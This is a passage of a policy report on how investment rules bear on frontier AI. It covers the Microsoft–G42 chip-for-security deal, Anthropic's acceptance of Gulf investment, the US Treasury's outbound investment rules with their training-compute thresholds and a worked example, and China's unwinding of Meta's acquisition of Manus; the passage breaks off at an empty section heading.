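The system has also met political resistance over the companies that matter most to AI. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended ethical exclusions pending a review, after the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the rules might force the fund to sell the largest technology companies. The concern was the companies' work for Israel rather than AI safety, but a safety rule would affect many of the same companies. A fund that tracks the whole stock market can sell a coal producer with little effect on its returns, but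 selling Microsoft or Alphabet could change them significantly.

### Chips in exchange for investment and security

The United States has had more success by trading access to AI chips for commitments from Abu Dhabi. In a $1.5 billion deal announced in April 2024, Microsoft got a minority stake in G42 and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also made a binding agreement on security and responsible AI, developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. They described the agreement publicly but did not release the full text.

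Besides breaking with Huawei, G42 said in early 2024 that it had sold its investments in China. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. By then, the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400. The chips followed the security commitments, but outsiders cannot check how completely G42 removed its Chinese equipment. Microsoft runs the chips itself, so Washington can hold an American company responsible for them.

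President Trump expanded the bargain when he visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The UAE had promised in March to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

| Commitment | What is public | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, using American chips | Reuters reported a preliminary plan for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s for G42 |
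| Emirati money for US data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE | The principle, but no detailed timetable | MGX and partners bought the American company Aligned Data Centers and committed $5 billion to expand it |
| $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States | The total and the main sectors | No agreed list of deals to count against the total |
| Safeguards to keep American technology from reaching other countries | A general promise to align security rules | The November authorisation required strict security and reporting |

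The investment promises are harder to verify than the chip licences. Buying Aligned changed the owner of existing data centres but did not by itself add capacity. Anthropic's data centre projects borrowed $10.6 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the further $5 billion would pay for about half a gigawatt of buildings, a tenth of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. The $1.4 trillion pledge averages $140 billion a year, 14 times what MGX planned to invest annually.

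The United States has strong leverage here because Abu Dhabi has no equally good supplier of advanced AI chips, and the Commerce Department can license their export in stages. Press reports in 2025 described officials holding back licences while they waited for progress on Emirati investments. Washington could use the same method to impose safety conditions, such as outside tests of any frontier model trained on the Abu Dhabi campus. Neither government has announced such a requirement, and both want to build more computing capacity. A demand that Abu Dhabi invest less in American developers would contradict the central promise of the deal.

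Critics of the bargain include Democratic senators who objected to Abu Dhabi's business with Trump's family. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* lists the cryptocurrency exchange Binance among the companies the new fund has backed. MGX paid for a $2 billion stake in Binance with a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, which the family partly owns. The arrangement became public two weeks before the May 2025 agreement. The White House denied any conflict of interest. The payment gives outsiders a reason to want the terms published, though it does not prove that private business influenced the chip decisions.

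### The dispute over taking Gulf money

Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds, as Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* recounts. It had less control over who bought the Anthropic shares that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling that year. A Mubadala company agreed to buy about $500 million of them. The Dubai property developer Hussain Sajwani bought $50 million of them, a stake he now values at $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*.

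In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees in a memo obtained by Wired that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. He thought that the Gulf could supply $100 billion or more and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He acknowledged that the investment would enrich dictators. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his view that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle for a business to follow.

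Amodei's main safeguard was to limit the investors to a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" in Anthropic, according to The American Bazaar. In the memo, he treated large data centres in the Gulf as a more serious danger, because they would give authoritarian governments physical control over part of the AI supply chain. He also conceded that investors gain some informal influence when a company hopes they will join its next round.

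In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) accuses Anthropic of a double standard. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper argued that democracies must lead in AI and used China as its main example of an authoritarian danger. The paper did not mention that Abu Dhabi, a monarchy that Biddle describes as repressive, owns part of the company. Futurism also sees the change of policy as a retreat from Anthropic's ethical claims.

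Limiting the investors' rights is a good answer to the fear that Abu Dhabi will control Anthropic, and there is no public evidence that MGX has changed what the company trains or sells. But the limits don't address the objection that Anthropic is making an authoritarian state richer. MGX's $20 billion gain is probably several times what it paid. If Anthropic had refused the money, Abu Dhabi would have missed that gain but could still have profited from OpenAI and xAI.

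Amodei's argument that Anthropic needed the money was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Anthropic raised $13 billion that September, so a $5 billion investment would have covered 38% of the round. By late 2026, it could raise far larger sums from other investors.

### Whether a developer could replace the fund

Anthropic could easily have replaced MGX in 2026 if the fund had demanded limits on training. Investment firms including Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the May round. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* also lists six co-leaders, among them Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, and $15 billion from large cloud companies. By October Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). MGX could have invested at most $6.7 billion in February, about 5% of that amount.

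Anthropic's November listing weakened MGX's position further. Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of stock, and the company placed another $26 billion privately, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). Gulf News reported orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer. Real demand was lower, because investors often ask for more shares than they expect to receive. Even so, other buyers could have taken MGX's shares many times over.

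This could change, because Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times its October cash. If its sales disappointed and its share price fell, a fund willing to invest $10 billion could ask for much more in return. OpenAI may be more exposed to such demands while it remains unlisted, although MGX and all the smaller investors together supplied at most a tenth of its March funding round.

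Several sovereign wealth funds acting together would be harder to replace than MGX alone. MGX also has an unusual reason to support a common limit, because it has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which are rivals. If only Anthropic slowed down, the other two might take its customers, and MGX would recover some of its loss through its stakes in them. A limit on all three would protect each from the others, but Alphabet and Meta could keep training with their own earnings. The funds would also have to risk losing their places in oversubscribed rounds, which could be expensive given MGX's $20 billion gain.

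## The US outbound investment rules: limiting American money for Chinese AI

While CFIUS screens foreign investment in American companies, the Treasury's outbound investment rules restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing companies. Since 2 January 2025, the rules have banned some of these investments and required Americans to report others. Unlike most investment laws, they can treat an investment differently depending on how many operations a company used to train a model.

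President Biden ordered the programme in August 2023, saying that some American investments could help China develop sensitive military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber technology. The U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) contains the detailed rule. The programme's definition of China includes Hong Kong and Macau.

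American investors who want to buy part of a Chinese company have to work out for themselves whether the rule forbids the deal, requires them to report it, or does neither. Reportable deals don't need permission, and investors have until 30 days after closing to notify the Treasury.

### Who has to comply, and for which deals

The rule binds American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. A French investor working from San Francisco has to comply. American companies must also take all reasonable steps to stop the foreign companies and funds they control from making forbidden investments, and must report any reportable investments they make.

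The rule covers only investments in Chinese companies that do the work it lists, such as developing certain AI systems. A company counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters, main place of business or legal registration in China, or if Chinese people, companies or state bodies own at least half of it. A holding company in another country also counts if it has a stake in a Chinese company that does the listed work and that company accounts for more than half of the holding company's revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses.

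Six kinds of deal fall within the rule:

- buying shares, or a claim that can turn into shares, such as a convertible loan
- turning such a claim into shares
- making a loan that carries rights typical of shares, such as a cut of the profits or a say in who sits on the board
- buying, leasing or developing property or other assets in China to start a business that does the listed work
- entering a joint venture with a Chinese partner, anywhere in the world, to do that work
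- putting money into a foreign fund that will probably invest in Chinese AI, chip or quantum companies, if the fund then makes an investment the rule covers

The rules do not cover ordinary loans. An American bank can lend at a fixed interest rate to a Chinese developer whose shares it could not legally buy, and it can take those shares as collateral. If the borrower defaults and the bank seizes the shares, the seizure usually counts as an investment. CFIUS review has much the same gap for foreign loans to American companies.

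The biggest exemption is for securities that trade on a stock exchange or over the counter, in any country or currency. Americans can also buy mutual funds and exchange-traded funds registered with the SEC, whatever Chinese shares the funds hold. A limited partner, who puts money into a private fund but does not run it, is exempt if the commitment is $2 million or less, or if the fund promises by contract not to use the money for deals the rule covers. These exemptions lapse if the investor gets rights, such as a board seat, that go beyond the standard protections of a minority shareholder.

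Some narrower exemptions cover commitments that investors signed before 2025, purchases that remove every Chinese owner from a company, and shares that employees receive as pay. The Treasury can also exempt a single deal in the national interest and attach binding conditions. In principle it could use such conditions to demand safety testing from a Chinese developer, but the factors it considers concern American supply chains, defence production and technological leadership.

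An investor is responsible for what it knew and what it could have found out through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". The Treasury looks at the questions the investor asked, the assurances it sought in the contract, and its checks of public information and commercial databases. An evasive answer from the company is a warning sign. An investor who learns only after closing that the rule covered the deal must report it within 30 days of learning this, and the Treasury can still find that the investor should have known earlier.

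### The tests for AI developers

A Chinese company falls within the AI part of the rule if it develops a system that meets any one of these tests.

| Test | Investors must report | Investors may not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | The system's design suits it for such use | The design is exclusively for such use, or the developer intends such use |
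| Cyber security, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control | The developer intends such use | No separate ban |
| Training compute, any data | More than 10²³ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Training compute, mainly biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations (the general test) | More than 10²⁴ operations |

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Biological sequence data describe genes and proteins. For models trained mainly on such data, the ban starts at a tenth of the usual compute threshold, so it can cover much smaller models.

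The rules prohibit an otherwise reportable deal if the Chinese company is on certain American blacklists. The best known is the Entity List, which the Commerce Department uses to restrict exports to named companies.

Under the rule, "develop" includes design and substantial modification, so a company that sells software built on another developer's unmodified model is not developing an AI system. A company that adapts another developer's model only for its own internal use is not developing one either, unless that use is sensitive, such as surveillance or robot control.

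The compute limit for a ban was already low by American standards when the rule took effect. It is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which was then nearly two years old. Yet it was too high to catch the best-known Chinese model of the time. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters (the model's internal numbers) for each token, or fragment of text, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

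6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An American could therefore have bought a stake in DeepSeek after V3 and only had to report it, if no other test applied. DeepSeek had come close to the best American models with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute. A fixed number of operations is a poor test of a model's abilities when developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less compute.

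Other parts of the rule cover the hardware for training. Americans may not invest in Chinese companies that design advanced AI chips or manufacture logic chips with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or better. They also may not invest in a company that builds, sells or installs a supercomputer with at least 200 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second) of single-precision computing power in about 1,200 cubic metres or less. About 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that threshold, so an investor cannot avoid the AI tests by paying for the developer's computer cluster.

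### An example

Suppose a Californian venture capital fund offers $30 million for 6% of an unlisted start-up in Shanghai. The start-up has built a customer service chatbot for shops, using a 70-billion-parameter model that it trained on 15 trillion tokens.

The rule applies because an American fund is buying shares in a start-up headquartered in China, and no exemption fits because the start-up's shares do not trade publicly. The start-up has no military or police customers, wants none, and is on no blacklist. Its training compute was 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is above the notification threshold of 10²³ and below the prohibition threshold of 10²⁵, so the fund can invest but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing.

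The fund can calculate this only if the start-up discloses the size of its model and its training data. A careful fund would ask for both figures and have the start-up confirm them in the contract. Small changes to the facts would change the result.

| Change to the example | Result under the current rule |
|---|---|
| The model has 200 billion parameters, which raises compute to 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Forbidden |
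| The training data are mainly gene and protein sequences | Forbidden, because 6.3 × 10²⁴ exceeds 10²⁴ |
| The start-up is on the Entity List | Forbidden |
| The fund lends $30 million at a fixed interest rate, with no other rights | Outside the rule |
| The start-up lists in Hong Kong and the fund buys its shares on the exchange | Exempt |

The exemption for publicly traded shares also covers companies on the Entity List. Under this rule, an American who could not buy shares from a blacklisted start-up could buy them on an exchange after the company went public.

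### About 100 notifications and one fine

The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in the rule's first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals, and concerned both chips and AI. In 2024 the Treasury had expected 318 a year, or about 560 over 21 months.

Investors may be avoiding China, or structuring their deals to fit an exemption. Some may not know they have to report, or may choose not to. The Treasury's forecast may also have been too high. The total is consistent with all of these explanations. The rule also generally forbids the Treasury to publish what investors tell it, so outsiders cannot see how many reports concerned companies that train large models.

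The Treasury's first penalty shows that it will pursue even small deals. On 19 April 2025 a Chinese fund put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The fund's American parent, Amidi, also owns the business behind the start-up investor Plug and Play. The investment was legal, but Amidi failed to report it, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). The Treasury issued the $200,000 penalty in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty for Violation of the Outbound Investment* (2026).

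Amidi's fine was more than twice the investment. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of a fixed amount and twice the value of the deal. *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025) gives the fixed amount for 2025 as $377,700, so Amidi paid a little over half of the maximum for a missing form. For a forbidden investment of $100 million, the fine could reach $200 million, and the Treasury could also force the investor to sell. Deliberate violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

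This gives American investors good reason to report, but the Treasury still has to find the deals they hide. The Noematrix case involved a small Chinese fund under a known American company, so it doesn't show whether the Treasury could trace American money that reached a developer through several foreign funds.

### The COINS Act and the October 2026 proposal

The programme originally depended on a national emergency that President Biden had declared and a later president could have ended. The Congressional Research Service notes that some members of Congress had pursued outbound restrictions since 2016. On 18 December 2025, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defence law, gave the programme a permanent legal basis. The Act added its provisions to the Defense Production Act, which also contains those on CFIUS.

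The COINS Act added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the three original sectors and let the Treasury add more, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). It also extended the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. None of these four countries has a frontier AI developer, so the restrictions on China are still the relevant ones for AI training.

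On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed a new rule under the Act. It would drop the compute thresholds and forbid Americans to invest in any covered company that develops any kind of AI system. The proposal calls these "super intelligence systems", the Trump administration's new name for AI. The term usually means AI far more capable than people, but here it includes ordinary software. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) interprets the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. Under the rule, Americans could not invest in the Shanghai start-up in the example, and might also be barred from investing in a carmaker that develops its own driving software.

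Rhodium Group attributes the change to a recognition that AI is advancing too quickly for one benchmark to identify the advanced models. DeepSeek V3 supports this reasoning. The Treasury could have lowered the thresholds instead, since the 2024 rule required it to reassess them periodically. But lower thresholds would also have needed frequent revision, and investors would still have relied on Chinese companies to disclose their compute use.

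In 2024 the Treasury considered covering the whole AI sector but decided against it. It estimated that a ban regardless of end use would cost the American economy significantly more than a narrower one, and it wanted to spare commercial systems that posed no security risk. The new proposal would impose that cost. It would also end most reporting on Chinese AI deals, because investors report the deals they are allowed to make, so the Treasury would lose a source of information about which Chinese companies train large models and who funds them.

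Three further changes would make the restrictions harder to avoid:

- **Covered companies.** The rule would reach any company whose management a Chinese person or state body can direct, by contract or otherwise. It would also look at where a company does most of its business, so moving the headquarters abroad would no longer be enough. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury wants to prevent a repeat of the American firm Benchmark's investment in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore.
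- **American executives abroad.** An American who is a director or senior manager of a foreign company already may not direct a deal that would be forbidden to Americans, and has to stay out of the approval, the documents and the negotiations. The proposal would also make such executives personally report any reportable deal that they direct. This would matter mainly for chips, because few reportable AI deals would remain.
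- **Military companies.** Reportable deals would become forbidden if the company or one of its affiliates is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) adds a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies, a sector that the proposal would also bring under the rule.

Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the proposal would apply only to investments above $50,000. The current rule has no such minimum. It does use a $50,000 threshold to decide whether a holding company with stakes in several Chinese companies is covered, adding up only the stakes that each account for at least $50,000 a year of its revenue, income or spending. Amidi's $92,478 investment would have been too large for the proposed exemption.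 The exemption would help individuals who put small sums into start-ups, but $50,000 is negligible next to the cost of training a frontier model.

Comments on the proposal close on 7 December 2026, and the COINS Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The 2024 rule stays in force until then, and the new one would not apply to past investments, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official, told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal was an early step towards stricter enforcement.

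### How much American money there was to stop

The best count of earlier American investment is *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023), by Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It covers 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. American investors took part in 401 of them, about 17%, and those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of the total.

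The $40.2 billion figure overstates the American contribution because it includes what other investors paid in the same rounds. Even so, it averages less than $6 billion a year over seven years. In February 2025, the Chinese technology company Alibaba alone announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, about three times as much per year as all the rounds with American investors had raised.

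Most of the American investment had also stopped before the rule took effect. Reuters reported in August 2023, using PitchBook data, that American venture capital investment in China across all sectors, not only AI, fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022. Investors had put just $1.2 billion into Chinese technology start-ups by that point in 2023.

A comparison of 2024 with 2025 would therefore start from an already very low level of investment. China's crackdown on its own technology companies and its slowing economy had made investment there less attractive. Investors may also have pulled back because they expected restrictions, which Washington had been discussing for years. In that case, the policy reduced investment before it became law. These figures don't separate the rule's effect from the other causes, but the rule probably did more to prevent a recovery in American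 investment than to cause the fall.

### Who replaced the Americans

Chinese developers have other sources of money. The Chinese state set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, in January 2025. Two months later, officials announced a broader fund for technology start-ups that they hoped would attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. Large technology companies also back smaller developers. Alibaba, for example, has bought stakes in MiniMax and Moonshot AI.

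Investors from other countries can still fund Chinese AI developers. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined a funding round of about $400 million at the Beijing developer Zhipu in 2024. The outbound rules do not bind such a fund unless Americans control it or direct its decision to invest.

Zhipu is a good test of whether other funding can replace American money, because both the outbound rule and the Entity List cut off its access to private American capital. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, within weeks of the outbound rule taking effect. A year later, Zhipu listed in Hong Kong and raised about $560 million. MiniMax listed there the next day and raised about $620 million.

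These listings also let Americans invest in the developers again, because the current rule allows them to buy the shares on the exchange. These purchases help a developer only indirectly, by supporting the price of its next share issue. It is less clear whether an American could have bought shares directly from Zhipu in the listing, because the exemption covers a security that already "trades".

Zhipu and MiniMax raised little by American standards. Their combined $1.18 billion is less than the roughly $1.7 billion it costs to lease Anthropic's one-gigawatt TPU fleet for three months. Independent Chinese developers might therefore run short of capital if they tried to train on that scale. But they would also need the chips, and American export controls restrict the supply. As long as chips are the tighter limit, taking away some of a developer's funding may not reduce its training at all.

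Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, was paying for DeepSeek's research, and DeepSeek trained one of China's strongest models without needing American venture capital. Alibaba could also pay for its own training. Liang's remark is weak evidence about start-ups without a rich owner.

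Money would matter more if Chinese developers gained access to many more chips, whether from Chinese factories or through looser export controls. State funds and large companies could probably supply much of the money, though they are imperfect replacements for venture capital. Officials who are held responsible for losing public money may avoid risky start-ups, and a developer may not want to depend on Alibaba when the two sell competing models. When the state replaces an American investor, it also gains influence over the developer. The outbound rules may therefore affect who owns Chinese developers more than how much training they do, and the change in ownership may suit the Chinese government.

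### Expertise and contacts

Supporters of the rules reply that American investors provide much more than cash. The Treasury says their money often comes with "intangible benefits", including managerial help, a better reputation, introductions to skilled staff and other investors, and access to markets and further finance. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can".

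This argument explains why the rules exempt listed shares and cover venture capital. Someone who buys shares on an exchange gives the company no advice, whereas a venture capital partner may help hire its chief scientist. Weinstein and Luong found that 91% of the deals with American participants were venture capital investments, so most of the money went to companies at a stage when outside help could be useful. This does not show how much the help improved their models.

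The benefit has probably shrunk as Chinese investors have gained experience. Sequoia Capital, one of the most successful American venture firms, announced in June 2023 that it would split off its Chinese business, which now operates independently as HongShan. The Chinese partners kept their knowledge and contacts, so they may be nearly as useful to a start-up in Beijing as they were before the split.

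The rules also leave open a more direct route for expertise. An American engineer can join a Chinese AI developer and accept its shares as pay, because employee shares are exempt. Other laws, including export controls, may restrict what the engineer can do there. But a researcher who has worked on frontier models could probably help a Chinese developer more than an investor who attends its board meetings could.

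The supporters' argument is weak for a developer as large as Alibaba, which already has managers, contacts and access to finance. It is stronger for a young company that wants to sell abroad or hire from American universities. The outbound rules may therefore do little to slow today's leading Chinese developers while weakening some of their future competitors.

### Whether allies will adopt similar rules

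Chinese AI companies can more easily replace American money while investors in Europe, the Gulf and Asia remain free to invest in them. Taiwan has long required its companies to get approval for investments in China, but most American allies have nothing as strict as the American rule.

As a first step, the European Commission recommended in January 2025 that member states review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology since 2021, with full reports due by June 2026. The recommendation was not binding, and it asked governments only to collect information, not to restrict investment. Britain can use its National Security and Investment Act against some purchases abroad, but only if the foreign company does business in Britain or supplies customers there.

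The 2024 rule gives allies a modest incentive to adopt outbound rules of their own. The Treasury can exempt certain deals involving a country that addresses similar risks with its own measures, which could make it easier for Americans to invest in that country's companies. Rhodium Group expects Washington to add pressure through trade agreements, many of which contain broad promises to align investment screening and export controls. It reasons that the new American rule would otherwise put American companies at a disadvantage, above all in biotechnology, where European drug makers could still invest in Chinese discoveries that their American rivals could not.

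European governments have reasons to resist a ban on investing in every Chinese company that develops AI. It would affect carmakers and industrial groups with large businesses in China, and Beijing could retaliate against them. A narrower rule covering only military uses or the largest models would be easier to accept, but Washington is moving away from that design.

The Gulf funds would be a more important addition for AI because they have the money and a record of investing in Chinese developers. Washington could use its leverage over chip exports to ask them to give up their Chinese investments, as G42 says it has done. That would cut off a larger source of replacement money than the European reviews have so far, although China's own state funds and technology companies could still invest.

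## Manus: two governments and one AI company

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little human help. Its makers started in China, raised money from an American venture capital firm, moved to Singapore and sold their company to Meta. The US Treasury questioned the American funding, and China later reversed the sale.

### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

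Xiao Hong, a Chinese entrepreneur, started Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022, and its engineers built the early version of Manus. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, which gives the fullest chronology, dates a sister company in Singapore to around 2023. The group's parent company was in the Cayman Islands.

Manus launched by invitation in March 2025, and Chinese state media celebrated it as the next DeepSeek. Within two months Butterfly Effect had raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an early investor in eBay and Uber. A Benchmark partner joined the board. Press reports put the company's valuation at about $500 million.

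Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (May 2025) reported that the Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the outbound investment rules covered the deal. That summer Butterfly Effect moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, cut its Chinese workforce and stopped serving users in China. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

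On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed a price, but most press estimates fall between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. China's Commerce Ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would examine the deal. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

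Meta maintained that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law", according to DW, but it obeyed the order. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. Manus announced its return to independence on 11 August. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) adds that the company planned to give some users a day to copy the data they had generated since the takeover, then delete it.

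### Who owns Manus now

The founders and three Chinese investors bought Meta out for about what it had paid. The investors were the technology company Tencent and the venture capital firms ZhenFund and HSG, the former Chinese arm of Sequoia. Tencent took over the stake Benchmark originally held and became the largest outside shareholder, with a minority holding. Nobody has published the exact size of each stake.

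In October Manus raised more than $500 million in a round led by two Chinese investment firms, Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Zhitong Caijing reported in September that Manus was seeking a valuation of $4 billion. If it got that price, Meta gave up a gain of up to $2 billion. Manus's annual recurring revenue had reached $400–500 million by June, though 凤凰网科技's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026) notes that Meta's advertising system contributed to the growth.

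Chinese law requires the parties to a prohibited deal to restore the situation that existed before the investment. However, DoNews' *消息称腾讯牵头回购Manus* reports that Benchmark chose not to buy back in, so the shareholders after the separation were not the same as before. If Benchmark kept what Meta had paid for its shares, it roughly quadrupled its money in eight months. An unnamed source quoted in 杨 (2026), *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东*, said regulators had directed the change of shareholders so that Meta could leave. On that account, the Chinese government blocked the foreign money and also helped arrange its replacement.

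### Why the Treasury had a difficult case

To bring Benchmark's investment under the outbound rules, the Treasury had to establish that Butterfly Effect was a Chinese company and that it developed a type of AI system listed in the rules. Benchmark did not report the deal because its lawyers had advised that neither was true.

The lawyers argued that Butterfly Effect wasn't Chinese because it had a Cayman parent and staff in the United States, Singapore and Japan as well as China. The Treasury could have argued that the company's main place of business was in China, since it had not yet moved its core staff out of the country. It could also have invoked the rules' tests for Chinese ownership and for the Chinese subsidiary's share of the group's finances. The public record doesn't settle any of these points.

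Rhodium Group says the Treasury struggled because Manus had moved to Singapore. But Benchmark invested and the Treasury sent its questions before the headquarters moved. The move would have mattered more for later American investors, including Meta. Meta also promised that no Chinese owners would remain, which could have exempted its purchase.

The lawyers also argued that Manus was a "wrapper", a product built on other companies' models. It ran on models from Anthropic and Alibaba, among others, and its engineers fine-tuned (further trained) only some of them. The Treasury would have needed technical details of the fine-tuning to argue that it changed the models enough to count as development. It would also have had to show that the resulting system met one of the tests for compute or sensitive use.

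Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, weakened the wrapper argument by writing that the agent showed "emergent capabilities". Semafor suggests that a company like Manus could advance AI by finding better ways to run existing models, without training its own. The rules' compute tests measure training, so they would miss such progress.

Even if the Treasury had won on both points, Benchmark might only have been guilty of failing to file a form, as Amidi was.

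### How China reached a company in Singapore

The NDRC acted under the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which took effect in January 2021. The NDRC leads the review system jointly with the Commerce Ministry and houses the office that runs the reviews. According to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), this was the first time China had ordered parties to unwind a completed deal under the measures.

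Foreign investors must file before they take control of a business in fields that include "important information technology" and "key technologies". *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that an investor without a majority of the shares still has control if it can materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The initial check takes up to 15 working days, a general review 30 more and a special review another 60, which the office can extend. The office can clear a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and nobody can appeal against the decision.

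The measures cover indirect as well as direct investment in China. Chambers infers that the NDRC relied on the word "indirect" to apply them to a sale between an American buyer and a Singaporean company. The NDRC prohibited the acquisition of the Manus "project" without naming a company, which let it treat the product, the engineers and the successive companies as one business that began in China. The reasoning is plausible, but the NDRC's one-sentence decision gave no reasons, so companies cannot tell how strong a link to China has to be for the measures to apply.

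Chinese officials had several other laws to consider.

| Control | What it covers | Role in the Manus case |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment security review | Foreign control of businesses in sensitive fields | Basis of the April order |
| Technology export controls | Transfer abroad of technologies on an official list | Under assessment from January; no public finding |
| Data transfer rules | Sending personal or "important" data abroad | Under assessment from January; no public finding |
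| Outbound investment approval | Chinese companies putting money, technology or other assets into foreign ones | Under assessment from January; no public finding |
| Merger control | Deals that harm competition | Considered, according to press reports |

Technology export controls were an imperfect tool for keeping Manus's technology in China. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) points out that the official list has no specific entry for AI agents, large language models or generative AI. The closest entry covers personalised recommendation technology. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) says this entry probably covered Manus's reasoning software, though officials wrote it with recommendation algorithms in mind. Export and data rules also could not have returned the shares. Merger control might have, but the competition regulator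 would have needed evidence of harm and would have had to publish its reasons.

### Pressure on the founders and on Meta

An order against a foreign buyer works only if the government can punish refusal. In March 2026, a month before the order, Chinese authorities reportedly interviewed two Manus executives, Xiao and Ji, and advised them not to leave the country. The Commerce Ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* describes this as an exit ban, while Chambers, citing the Wall Street Journal, says it was guidance and not a formal ban. The difference may matter little in practice to a founder inside China.

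Morgan Lewis lists other sources of leverage China can use to enforce such an order, including founders' family ties and the buyer's revenue and suppliers in China. Meta sells advertising to Chinese companies, so it had business to lose. No public evidence shows which pressure mattered most.

China had much less power over the rest of the staff, most of whom had left the country. Its power over the technology was also limited. Before the order, Meta had begun to build Manus's technology into its chatbots, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. The parties could transfer shares back, delete data and close accounts, but they could not remove what Meta's engineers had learned in four months.

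### What the two interventions show

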